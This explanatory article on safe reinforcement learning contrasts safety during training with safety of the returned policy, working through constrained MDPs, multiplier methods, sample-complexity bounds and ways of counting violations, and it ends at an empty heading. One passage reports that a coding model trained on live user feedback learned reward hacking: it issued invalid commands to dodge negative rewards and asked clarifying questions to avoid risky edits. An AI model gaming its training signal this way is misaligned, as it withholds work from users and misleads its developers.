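# Safety during learning and safety of the final policy in reinforcement learning

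## What is the difference between learning safely and ending with a safe policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts over time towards the actions that score well. Outside a simulation, a bad trial can damage equipment or hurt someone. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that limits such harm. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as learning to maximise expected return in problems where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Under this definition, a method can produce a system that respects its limits once training is over, or it can keep the system within those limits throughout training. Many methods do only the first.

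Suppose a robot learns to carry parcels through an office building over repeated delivery runs, or episodes, of H = 20 steps each. At every step the robot is in some state (its position, the parcel on board, the people nearby) and takes an action (go forward, turn, wait). Each action yields a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher when the parcel gets closer to its destination, and a cost between 0 and 1, which is 0 in an empty corridor and close to 1 when the robot passes people at high speed. The total cost of an episode therefore lies between 0 and 20. The building's manager accepts at most 10, so the budget is τ = 10.

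A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot follows one policy for all 20 steps of an episode and may change it before the next episode. The same policy can cost 7 in the morning and 12 in the afternoon, because a door may happen to be shut or a meeting may have just ended. The budget applies to the expected cost, which is the average over very many episodes with the same policy. A policy that costs 4 half of the time and 14 the other half has an expected cost of 9, so it counts as safe even though half of its runs go over the budget of 10.

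A budget on expected total cost is too lax for some uses. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm whose motors have a torque limit that must hold at every step, because one breach can ruin the hardware. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways of writing a safety constraint, some of which must hold at every step with probability 1. The budget on expected total cost is among the most popular, partly because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward.

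### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Kushwaha and colleagues trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over one episode, and C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

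maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ τ

Some papers state the limit as a second reward that must stay above a threshold, which is equivalent after a change of sign.

The best safe policy may have to be random. Suppose the robot has only two routes, a lobby with an expected reward of 16 and an expected cost of 16, and a back corridor with an expected reward of 8 and an expected cost of 4. Always crossing the lobby exceeds the budget, while always using the back corridor is safe but earns only 8. A policy that picks each route with probability one half has an expected cost of (16 + 4) / 2 = 10, exactly on budget, and earns 12, the most any safe policy can earn here. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress this point in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, because a decision process without constraints always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

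### Why the learner has to explore

If the robot had a complete description of the building, it would not need to train. It could find the best safe policy from the probabilities of moving from state to state, the rewards and the costs by solving a linear program (a standard type of optimisation problem for which efficient solvers exist). A reinforcement learner lacks this description. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the learner is given the states and actions, the episode length and the budget, but not the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. After each episode it has a record of the states it visited, the actions it took, and the noisy rewards and costs that followed, so it has no data on corridors the robot did not enter.

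So the robot has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which researchers call exploration. A simple scheme is to take a random action now and then. García and Fernández point out that most exploration schemes do not account for the risk of the actions they select. A budget over a whole episode makes safe exploration harder, because the robot cannot tell whether a route stays within 10 until it can roughly estimate the cost of every stretch and the chance of ending up on each. Efroni and colleagues note that the agent can only estimate the constraints from the data it has.

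These estimates improve slowly, because the uncertainty about a spot's average cost after n visits is roughly proportional to 1/√n. A hundred visits therefore leave about ten times as much uncertainty as ten thousand.

### Regret, growth rates and high probability

Theorists measure the reward lost during learning as regret, the total shortfall over training compared with the best safe policy. If π★ is that policy and πk is the policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is the sum, over k from 1 to K, of R(π★) − R(πk). A robot that uses the back corridor every time is safe throughout training, but it loses 12 − 8 = 4 per episode, so its regret after 10,000 episodes is 40,000. A robot that crosses the lobby every time is unsafe, but it earns 16 per episode, more than the best safe policy, so its regret is negative. Low regret is therefore hard to interpret unless the safety costs are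 reported with it.

Most theorems describe how fast regret grows with K. O(√K) stands for a total that is at most a fixed multiple of √K. Õ(√K) means the same except that it also leaves out logarithmic factors, which grow very slowly, and Ω(√K) stands for a total of at least a fixed multiple of √K. If the regret is 20√K, the numbers run as follows:

| Episodes K | Total regret | Average per episode |
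|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.02 |

The total keeps rising while the average falls towards zero, so in the long run the robot earns almost as much per delivery as the best safe policy. The average also falls towards zero for any other total that grows more slowly than K, which is called sublinear. The back-corridor robot, by contrast, loses 4 per episode forever. The square root arises when the error in episode k is about 1/√k, because the errors of K episodes then add up to about 2√K. Theorems also use O(1) for a total that stays below some fixed number, possibly a very large one, however long training lasts.

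The same arithmetic is less reassuring for cost. If the robot's total cost above the budget grows like 20√K over K episodes, its average excess after a million episodes is only 0.02 per episode, but people in the building have borne a total excess of 20,000.

The phrase "with high probability" appears in nearly all of these theorems. Estimates from random data can mislead; the robot might happen to cross the lobby twenty times on quiet days. The designer therefore chooses a small number δ, and the theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Liu, Zhou and colleagues write safety during training as

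P( C(πk) ≤ τ for every k from 1 to K ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability covers the whole run. With δ = 0.01, on average at least 99 of every 100 such training runs contain no unsafe policy at all. A 99 per cent guarantee for each episode separately would be far weaker, as it would leave room for about 100 unsafe episodes in a run of 10,000.

Reducing δ widens the safety margins only slightly. In the algorithms of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, the margins grow with the square root of log(16S²AHK/δ), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and K the number of episodes. For a robot with 100 states, 4 actions and 10,000 episodes, cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the logarithm from about 30 to about 35 and widens the margins by about 7 per cent.

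### Two questions about one training run

Suppose the robot trains for K = 10,000 episodes. It spends the first 400 on policies with an expected cost of 13, while it finds out what the lobby is like, and then settles on a policy with an expected cost of 9.5. One can ask two things about this run:

- Is the policy returned after K episodes safe? Yes, since 9.5 is below 10.
- Were the K policies played on the way safe? No, since 400 of them were over the budget by 3.

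Those 400 episodes are not a concern if they took place in a simulator, but if they took place among office workers, the good final policy does not undo them.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tracked the running total of safety violations while soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm with no safety mechanism of its own, learned a task. The total climbed and then leveled off, because the learned policy increasingly avoided violations as training converged. The level at which it flattened is the number of violations it took to learn that policy. Training with a valid safety filter, which replaces dangerous actions before the system carries them out, kept the system safe throughout.

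Definitions of a good final policy leave out what happened during training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) requires the returned policy's reward to be within ε of the best safe policy's. The policy's cost may exceed the budget by up to ε under relaxed feasibility, but may not exceed it under strict feasibility. For the robot with ε = 0.5, the cost limits are 10.5 and 10. The paper defines total violation over the K training episodes separately, so a policy can meet either standard even if the learner exceeded the budget during training.

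Papers use similar terms for both kinds of safety. Liu and colleagues (2026) use "zero violation" to describe the near-optimal policy their algorithm returns, whereas Liu and colleagues (2021) use "zero constraint violation" to describe every policy the learner plays in training. Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in their introduction that unsafe actions during training can cause accidents, but their main theorems concern how many episodes are needed to obtain a good policy at the end.

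In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a factory robot arm that could harm itself, the plant or people nearby while learning to assemble a new product. They noted that earlier methods could converge to policies that satisfy the constraints, but that for problems with continuous states and actions, no policy search method guaranteed this for every policy during learning. Their algorithm guarantees that the policy nearly satisfies the constraints after each update. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) called it crucial to guarantee safety "during training as well as deployment". They objected that the popular Lagrangian method, which subtracts a penalty for unsafe behavior from the reward, gives a safe policy only in the limit of long training, with little assurance about earlier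 policies. Efroni and colleagues (2020) took a middle course, allowing the learner to violate its constraints during training as long as the sum of the violations grows more slowly than the number of training episodes.

Guarantees of safety during training remained rare for this kind of constraint. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues note whether each method's proof covers safety during training, after convergence, or both. Among the listed methods that learn by interaction under a budget on expected total cost, only DOPE has a guarantee that covers training. The list is selective and omits the 2021 algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, which also has such a guarantee.

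### The guarantees, from weakest to strongest

A theorem about safety in a CMDP usually gives one of the following:

- **Safe final or mixture policy:** the policy the learner returns, or a random draw from all the policies it played, is safe, exactly or within a small error.
- **Small signed violation:** the sum of cost minus budget over all episodes grows more slowly than K, with safe episodes offsetting unsafe ones.
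- **Small positive violation:** the sum of the excesses alone, with no offsetting, grows more slowly than K.
- **Bounded positive violation:** the sum of the excesses stays below a fixed number, however many episodes follow.
- **Zero violation:** with high probability, every policy the learner plays is within the budget.

Starting with small signed violation, each guarantee in the list implies the one before it, except that a small signed violation makes only the mixture policy nearly safe. The policy the learner holds in the last episode may still exceed the budget.

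The term "hard constraints" is also ambiguous. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove results of the last three types and observe that the literature uses the term for all of them. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, reserve it for constraints that hold in every episode. This strongest guarantee requires the learner to start with a policy that is already known to stay under the safety budget by some margin.

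## When is a safe final policy enough, and how is one obtained?

A safe final policy is enough when earlier policies cannot hurt anyone or break anything. This is the case when the learner trains in a simulator, works in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment that nobody depends on), or only studies records of past decisions. Even then, the final policy's safety in use depends on how accurately the training data represent the real task.

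### Where violations during training do no harm

Driving is a common example of training in a simulator, where a crash uses computing time but hurts no one. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes simulators that run fast enough for very large amounts of practice because they represent traffic as objects, such as vehicles and lanes, and leave out raw sensor data. Researchers often train in them by self-play, in which the learner's own policy also drives the other cars. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), one policy drove up to 64 cars per scene, and early in training the cars moved at random and crashed often. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that another self-play system, Gigaflow, practised over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days. Gigaflow's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between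 collisions or departures from the road.

Such a result holds for the simulated traffic but may not hold for other traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained driving policies for 100 billion steps, then tested them against copies of a self-play policy and against cars that followed a simple hand-written rule. The rate of at-fault collisions differed between the two tests, and longer training did not eliminate the difference.

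Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers train models like Composer, Cursor's coding model, mainly in simulated coding environments. They say this has worked very well because a computer is much easier to simulate faithfully than a robot's surroundings. If a half-trained model deletes the wrong files during this training, the developers can reset the environment.

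In medicine, safety and ethical concerns often rule out trial and error on patients, so researchers use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of historical data. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* describes a policy learned this way for giving steroids to patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers trained and tested it on the records of 3,070 patients, then checked it on those of 372 patients from a second database. No patient received a dose chosen by the policy, so its performance in use remained untested. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* warns that offline methods often produce policies that do well in development and fail once in use.

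### Where a safe final policy is not enough

Some tasks have no faithful simulator. A robot hand with several fingers, for example, makes stiff, abrupt contacts with objects, and small errors in simulating these contacts matter. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid* (2026) notes that simulation helps where it is accurate, but that a new hand or task still requires learning on the real robot. Every exploratory mistake there uses up robot time and staff attention. One remedy is for a person to watch the robot and take over before a failure it cannot undo. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hardware damage and collisions among the risks of such training, and proposes replacing constant human supervision with automatic interventions derived from a single demonstration.

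Other systems keep learning after their release. Jackson and colleagues found users harder to simulate than computers, so they also train Composer on the responses of real users. They turn users' reactions to the released version into rewards, update the model, test it for regressions and release it again, as often as every five hours. In a comparison with live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

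The same process let bad behavior reach users. The developers at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The developers found both behaviors and changed the training signal. This kind of training has no final policy because every version goes to users, and a guarantee about the last version would leave out nearly all the people affected.

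### The multiplier method

For the cases in which only the final policy matters, the usual method is the primal-dual or multiplier method. It puts a price on cost. Write λ for the price of one unit of expected cost. The Lagrangian combines reward, cost and price in one number:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − τ)

A policy π scores R(π), minus λ for each unit it goes over the budget or plus λ for each unit it leaves unused. Suppose an opponent chooses λ ≥ 0 to minimize this score. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can lower the score without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent does best by setting λ to zero, which leaves R(π). The policy with the highest score against this opponent is therefore the best safe policy, π★.

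The order of the two choices does not matter in a CMDP, a property that mathematicians call strong duality. This makes the problem easier, because for any fixed price the search for a policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no constraint, in which each action earns its reward minus λ times its cost. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, start from a price of zero and alternate between two updates. In the notation of costs and budgets these are:

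1. **Policy update:** choose the policy πt that maximises R(π) − λt C(π).
2. **Price update:** set λt+1 = λt + η (C(πt) − τ), and keep the result between 0 and a cap U.

The Lagrange multiplier rises after a policy that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. The step size η controls how fast it changes.

The parcel robot has a cost budget of 10 and can take either the lobby route (reward 16, cost 16) or the back corridor (reward 8, cost 4). Each route's cost differs from the budget by 6, so with η = 0.05, each update changes the Lagrange multiplier by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3.

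| Iteration | Price λ | Lobby, 16 − 16λ | Corridor, 8 − 4λ | Route chosen | Cost minus budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 8 | lobby | +6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 6.8 | lobby | +6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | lobby | +6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 4.4 | corridor | −6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | lobby | +6 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 4.4 | corridor | −6 |

From here on the robot switches between the two routes forever, because they are equally good at a penalty weight of 2/3 and the weight keeps moving above and below that value. Smaller steps keep the weight closer to 2/3 but do not stop the switching. The best safe policy mixes the two routes, but the policy update has no constraint to meet, so it can always do as well by choosing just one. Even at a weight of exactly 2/3, the mix would score no better than either route alone. Some newer methods change the updates so that the individual policies also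 converge.

### Why the average settles

The average of the policies behaves much better than any one of them. In the first 100 iterations the robot chooses the lobby 51 times and the corridor 49 times, for an average cost of 10.12 and an average reward of 12.08. After 1,000 iterations the averages are 10.012 and 12.008, close to the best safe policy's cost of exactly 10 and reward of exactly 12.

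For the cost, the reason lies in the price update. Each change in the price equals η times that iteration's excess over the budget, so the changes add up to η times the total excess. As long as the limits 0 and U do not cut any update short,

average excess over T iterations = (λT+1 − λ1) / (ηT)

The Lagrange multiplier stays between 0 and U, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. In the example it is 0.6 / (0.05 × 100) = 0.12 after 100 iterations, which matches the average cost of 10.12.

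For the reward, the reason lies in the policy update. The policy πt has the highest value of R(π) − λt C(π), so its value is at least that of π★, whose cost is at most τ. Rearranging gives

R(π★) − R(πt) ≤ λt (τ − C(πt))

A policy can therefore earn less than π★ only when it leaves part of the budget unused, and its shortfall is at most the Lagrange multiplier times the unused part. The robot takes the corridor when the multiplier is 0.9 and leaves 6 of the budget unused, so it may fall short by up to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 (the true shortfall is 4). It takes the lobby when the multiplier is 0.6 and exceeds the budget by 6, so it must earn at least 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 more than π★ (it actually earns 4 more). The net shortfall over each such pair of iterations is at most 5.4 − 3.6 = 1.8, or 0.9 per iteration. Smaller steps bring the two multipliers closer together and lower this bound in proportion.

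Vaswani and colleagues prove in general that the mixture policy, which picks one of the T iterates at random, comes within a chosen error of the best reward and exceeds the budget by at most the same error. The number of iterations grows with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes four times as many.

The proof requires a cap U above the optimal multiplier λ★. To choose U, we can bound λ★ using the Slater constant ζ, the largest margin by which any policy stays under the budget. At λ★, the maximum of the Lagrangian over policies equals R(π★), which is at most H. The policy with the lowest expected cost already gives the Lagrangian a value of at least λ★ζ, so λ★ is at most H/ζ. For the robot, ζ = 10 − 4 = 6, so λ★ is at most 20/6, or about 3.3.

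Whether the switching does harm depends on where the iterations take place. Vaswani and colleagues run all of them on a computer, with transition probabilities estimated from a simulator's samples, so no robot crosses the lobby. If a learner ran each iterate in the building, the robot would cross the lobby in about every second episode.

### From the training run to the returned policy

A learner without such a simulator has to collect its data by acting. Liu and colleagues (2026) showed how to turn a guarantee about the whole training run into one about the policy the learner returns. In every episode, their algorithm runs the two updates many times on its current estimate of the environment and plays the resulting mixture. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each action and subtracts one from the estimated cost, with the largest bonuses for actions the learner has rarely tried. The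 algorithm therefore underestimates the cost of unfamiliar places, so it tends to visit them and can exceed the budget.

After K episodes the algorithm returns a mixture, π̄, that picks each of the K policies it played with probability 1/K. The expected reward and cost of a mixture are the averages of its members' rewards and costs. It follows directly that

R(π★) − R(π̄) = regret / K

C(π̄) − τ = signed violation / K

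If regret and signed violation both grow more slowly than K, the returned policy's reward approaches that of the best safe policy, and its excess cost shrinks to zero. The proof needs no information about individual episodes, which makes it simple but limits what it can guarantee.

In the robot's run of 10,000 episodes, 400 had a cost of 13 and the rest had a cost of 9.5, so the signed violation is 400 × 3 − 9,600 × 0.5 = −3,600. The mixture's average cost is therefore 10 − 0.36 = 9.64, which is below the limit of 10 and counts as safe, but it has a 4 per cent chance of picking a policy with a cost of 13.

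How much this matters depends on how often the robot draws a policy. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) defines the mixture as one policy drawn uniformly at random from the iterates. A robot that draws afresh before every delivery has an average cost of 9.64 over many deliveries and uses an unsafe policy for about one in 25. If its owner instead draws one policy at installation and keeps it, the robot has a 4 per cent chance of exceeding the budget for as long as it is in use. The theorem covers both robots because its expectation includes the random draw.

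A designer can also combine the members into a single randomised policy that takes each action in each state as often as the mixture does on average. This policy has the same expected reward and cost as the mixture, and it avoids the risk of drawing one bad member and using it permanently. Calculating the frequencies requires the transition probabilities, but the learner has only estimates of them.

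### How many episodes a safe final policy takes

The size of the regret and of the violation determines how long training must last. Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that both grow roughly like √(SAH³K), if the updates within each episode are accurate enough. Dividing by K gives an average error of √(SAH³/K), which falls to ε once K reaches about

SAH³ / ε²

This is the number of episodes needed under relaxed feasibility, where the returned policy may exceed the budget by up to ε. It matches the lower bound for learning without a constraint, so when a small violation is allowed, the constraint does not raise the number of episodes needed beyond that bound. The algorithm uses a loosened budget of τ + ε/2, which some policy always stays below by at least ε/2. This keeps the optimal Lagrange multiplier below a known limit however small ζ is, so the number of episodes does not depend on ζ.

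For a robot with S = 100 states, A = 4 actions, H = 20 steps and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 12.8 million episodes before constants and logarithmic factors. This is the worst case over all problems of that size, and a robot in a particular building may need far fewer.

Strict feasibility, where the returned policy may not exceed the budget at all, takes about

SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²)

episodes. Here the algorithm works with a tightened budget of τ − Δ, and the room Δ absorbs its errors. Tightening costs reward, and a simple construction limits how much. Take a policy that follows π★ with probability 1 − Δ/ζ and the cheapest policy with probability Δ/ζ. The cheapest policy costs τ − ζ, so the combination costs at most τ − Δ and fits the tightened budget. It loses at most H in the fraction Δ/ζ of episodes, which makes ΔH/ζ on average. Liu and colleagues choose Δ = ζε/(2H), so that this loss is at most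 ε/2.

For the parcel robot, with ζ = 6 and ε = 0.5, this gives Δ = 0.075. The learner now has to bring its average error in cost below 0.075, where 0.5 was enough before. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of episodes, so an error smaller by a factor of H/ζ takes (H/ζ)² times as many, ignoring constants. With H = 20, τ = 10 and ε = 0.5:

| Slater constant ζ | Cost of the cheapest policy | Tightening Δ | Extra factor (H/ζ)² |
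|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.1 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.075 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.0125 | 400 |

With ζ = 1 the 12.8 million episodes become about 5 billion.

The returned mixture still contains every unsafe policy from the start of training, but the room left under the budget in later episodes gradually offsets the early excess. The bound on the signed violation is a term that grows like √K minus KΔ, where Δ is the tightening. If the excess grew like 20√K, a tightening of 0.075 would cancel it after about 71,000 episodes, and the mixture would then meet the budget exactly.

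The algorithm also needs ζ as an input. Vaswani and colleagues show that a learner with a simulator can estimate ζ to within a factor of 2, and that the number of extra samples required grows like 1/ζ².

### Why strict feasibility must cost more

No algorithm can avoid the extra factor in the worst case. Vaswani and colleagues proved this for learners with a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. They consider tasks that never end, where a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t. Here γ is slightly below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to the episode length H. Any algorithm that reliably returns a strictly safe policy within ε of the best needs at least on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples in the worst case. Their own algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues (2026) translate the bound to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)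 for episodes of fixed length. They add that it also applies to learners without a simulator, because a learner with a simulator could imitate them.

Vaswani and colleagues explain the reason with a choice between two actions. The first has reward H and cost τ + ζ, and the second has reward 0 and cost τ − ζ. The best safe policy takes each action half of the time and earns H/2. If the learner overestimates the second action's cost by a small amount e, it must take that action with probability ζ/(2ζ − e), or about 1/2 + e/(4ζ), to be sure of meeting the budget τ. This loses about He/(4ζ) in reward. With H = 20, an error of 0.1 in cost loses about 0.5 in reward when ζ = 1, but only about 0.06 when ζ = 8.

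To keep the loss in reward below ε, the learner must know the cost to within about εζ/H. Under relaxed feasibility, it can instead let a cost error of up to ε become a constraint violation and lose no reward. The formal proof uses a family of SA + 1 decision processes that differ only in the transition probabilities of single state-action pairs. A learner has to sample each of the SA pairs many times to tell which process it faces.

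### Several constraints, many states and endless tasks

Three papers from 2025 extend these results, all for learners with a generative model. The algorithm in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives each constraint its own Lagrange multiplier and updates all the multipliers together. Its sample bound grows in proportion to the number of constraints, m, under relaxed feasibility and to m³ under strict feasibility. Going from one constraint to three therefore multiplies the bound by 3 or by 27. That many samples suffice for this algorithm, but a better one might need fewer.

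Liu, Yang and Vaswani treat problems with too many states to list. They describe each state and action by d numerical features and assume that the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are linear in these features. d² then replaces SA in the bound, so the number of states no longer appears.

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study tasks that never end, where only the long-run average reward and cost per step matter. Two quantities replace the episode length: B, which bounds the expected number of steps before a policy settles into the states it keeps returning to, and M, which bounds how much the starting state can change the long-run totals. Their upper bounds also assume a limit on how much each policy's outcomes vary. For strict feasibility, they prove that their rate is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors,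 among algorithms that sample every state and action equally often.

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and G stands for 1/(1 − γ). The first row is in episodes, and the others are in samples from the simulator.

| Setting | Violation up to ε | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes of H steps (Liu and colleagues, 2026) | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| Discounted (Vaswani and colleagues) | SAG³/ε² | SAG⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
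| Discounted, m constraints (Buckley and colleagues) | mSAG³/ε² | m³SAG⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| Discounted, d features (Liu, Yang and Vaswani) | d²G⁴/ε² | d²G⁶/(ε²ζ²) |
| Average reward (Wei and colleagues) | SA(B + M)/ε² | SA(B + M)/(ε²ζ²) |

The extra factor is the same in every row, apart from the additional m². In the average-reward setting, ζ is the room per step, so the factor appears as 1/ζ². The parcel robot's room of 6 over 20 steps is 0.3 per step, and 1/0.3² is again 11.1.

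The mixture is hardest to accept in the average-reward setting, where Wei and colleagues define it as drawing one deterministic policy at the start and following it forever. The best mixture needs at most two such policies. If the parcel robot's two routes were the only choices and its task never ended, half of all robots would always cross the lobby, the other half would never enter it, and together they would exactly meet the budget.

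## How are violations during learning counted?

A robot that changes its policy during training can meet a cost budget on average even if half of the policies it plays exceed it. Whether its run looks safe therefore depends on how one adds up the costs of its K policies. Researchers use two sums, both based on the excess in episode k, C(πk) − τ, which is the expected cost of that episode's policy minus the budget.

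signed violation = sum over k from 1 to K of (C(πk) − τ)

positive violation = sum over k from 1 to K of max{0, C(πk) − τ}

Episodes under the budget offset those over it only in the signed violation. If a task has several constraints, Efroni and colleagues compute the sum for each constraint and report the largest.

Suppose a learner switches back and forth every episode between a policy with an expected cost of 14 and one with an expected cost of 6, for 1,000 episodes, under a budget of 10. The excess alternates between +4 and −4, so the signed violation is 0. The positive violation is 500 × 4 = 2,000, and half of the episodes are unsafe. The table compares this run with three others of the same length.

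| Expected cost of the policies | Signed violation | Positive violation | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 6 in turn | 0 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 10 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 for 100 episodes, then 9.5 | −50 | 400 | 100 |
| 10.1 throughout | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

The alternating learner has the same signed violation as one that never exceeds the budget. The positive violation distinguishes the two, but it measures the size of the excess, not how often it occurs. For example, the run at 10.1 has the smallest positive violation of the three unsafe runs, although all of its episodes are unsafe.

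Efroni and colleagues call the offsetting "error cancellations". Other authors call the signed sum weak or soft and the positive sum strong or hard.

Gains and losses in reward can also cancel. If the parcel robot alternates between the lobby and the back corridor, its averages match those of the best safe policy, so its regret and its signed violation are both zero after every pair of episodes. Müller, Alatur and colleagues describe this case in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) and therefore apply the positive count to lost reward too.

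The appropriate sum depends on what the cost represents. If it is electricity, a delivery that uses little offsets one that uses a lot. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) regards the signed count as standard for such budgets and for long-run averages. The signed count makes little sense for collisions. Müller and colleagues observe that driving very carefully in the next episode does not help a car that has just hit a wall. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) notes that, under the positive count, a learner cannot make up for large early violations by playing very safe policies later.

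### From a total to a number of unsafe episodes

A bound on the positive violation also limits how many episodes exceed the budget by a given amount. If M episodes each exceed it by at least ε, they contribute at least Mε to the positive violation, so

M ≤ positive violation / ε

For the alternating learner and ε = 4, this gives 2,000 / 4 = 500, which is exactly right. For ε = 1 it gives 2,000, which is no help in a run of 1,000 episodes. The limit becomes useful when the positive violation grows more slowly than K. If it is at most 20√K and ε = 0.5:

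| Episodes K | Positive violation, at most | Episodes over by 0.5 or more, at most | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 4% |
| 100,000,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 0.4% |

The share of episodes that exceed the budget by more than ε shrinks towards zero, although their number keeps growing. Müller and colleagues use this to explain how a small positive violation makes learning safe, in the sense that most episodes stay within the budget or exceed it by at most ε.

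The conversion does not limit the number of very small excesses, such as those of the run at 10.1. A designer can limit these by giving the learner a tighter budget of τ − ε, because any policy that exceeds the real budget then exceeds the tighter one by more than ε. If the parcel robot aims for 9.5 and the bound of 20√K holds for that target, at most 40,000 of a million episodes exceed the real budget at all. The tighter budget lowers the reward, since the best mix of routes for 9.5 earns about 11.7 instead of 12. Müller and colleagues let ε shrink as K grows, so that this loss per episode also tends to zero. For a positive violation of order √K, their ε shrinks like 1/K^(1/4), and at most on the order of K^(3/4) episodes are unsafe.

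A bound on the signed violation gives no such limit, because episodes under the budget can offset those over it. Suppose the robot plays a policy with an expected cost of 11 for six episodes, uses the back corridor at a cost of 4 for the seventh, and repeats this forever. The signed violation returns to zero after every seventh episode, yet six out of seven episodes exceed the budget by 1, however long training lasts.

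### How OptCMDP learns

The debate over the two sums goes back to the 2020 paper by Efroni and colleagues. They analysed four algorithms for a learner that starts without knowing the transition probabilities, the rewards or the costs. Two of the algorithms choose each policy by linear programming, and two use a multiplier. OptCMDP, the basic linear programming method, does the following before each episode:

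1. **Estimate from counts.** For each step of the episode, the algorithm counts how often the learner has taken each action in each state. It averages the rewards and costs that followed, and it estimates the chance of each next state by the share of visits that led there.
2. **Build confidence intervals.** Around each average it places an interval that is narrow where the learner has much data and wide where it has little. The cost interval after n visits extends √(L/n) to either side, where L grows with the logarithm of the size of the problem.
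3. **Take the favourable end.** It replaces each reward by the top of its interval and each cost by the bottom. It also allows any transition probabilities inside their intervals.
4. **Solve a linear program.** Among all policies and all allowed transition probabilities, it finds the combination with the highest optimistic reward whose optimistic cost is at most τ.
5. **Play the policy** for one episode and update the counts.

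The variables in the linear program in step 4 are visit frequencies rather than the policy itself. Each visit frequency is the probability that the robot is in a given state and takes a given action at a given step. The expected cost of an episode is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the cost of its action, so the budget is a linear constraint. Further linear constraints ensure that the probability of being in a state at one step equals the probability of having moved there in the step before.

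When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the program uses a frequency for each combination of state, action and next state. A constraint such as "the robot moves from the door to the hall with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8" then becomes two linear inequalities. The policy's probability of taking an action in a state is the frequency of that action there in the solution, divided by the total frequency of the state.

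For a robot with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, this program has about 100 × 100 × 4 × 20 = 800,000 variables, and the learner solves it again before every episode. A variant called OptCMDP-bonus fixes the transition probabilities at their estimates and makes up for the error by subtracting more from the costs and adding more to the rewards. This cuts the number of variables to about 8,000.

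### Why optimism breaks the budget

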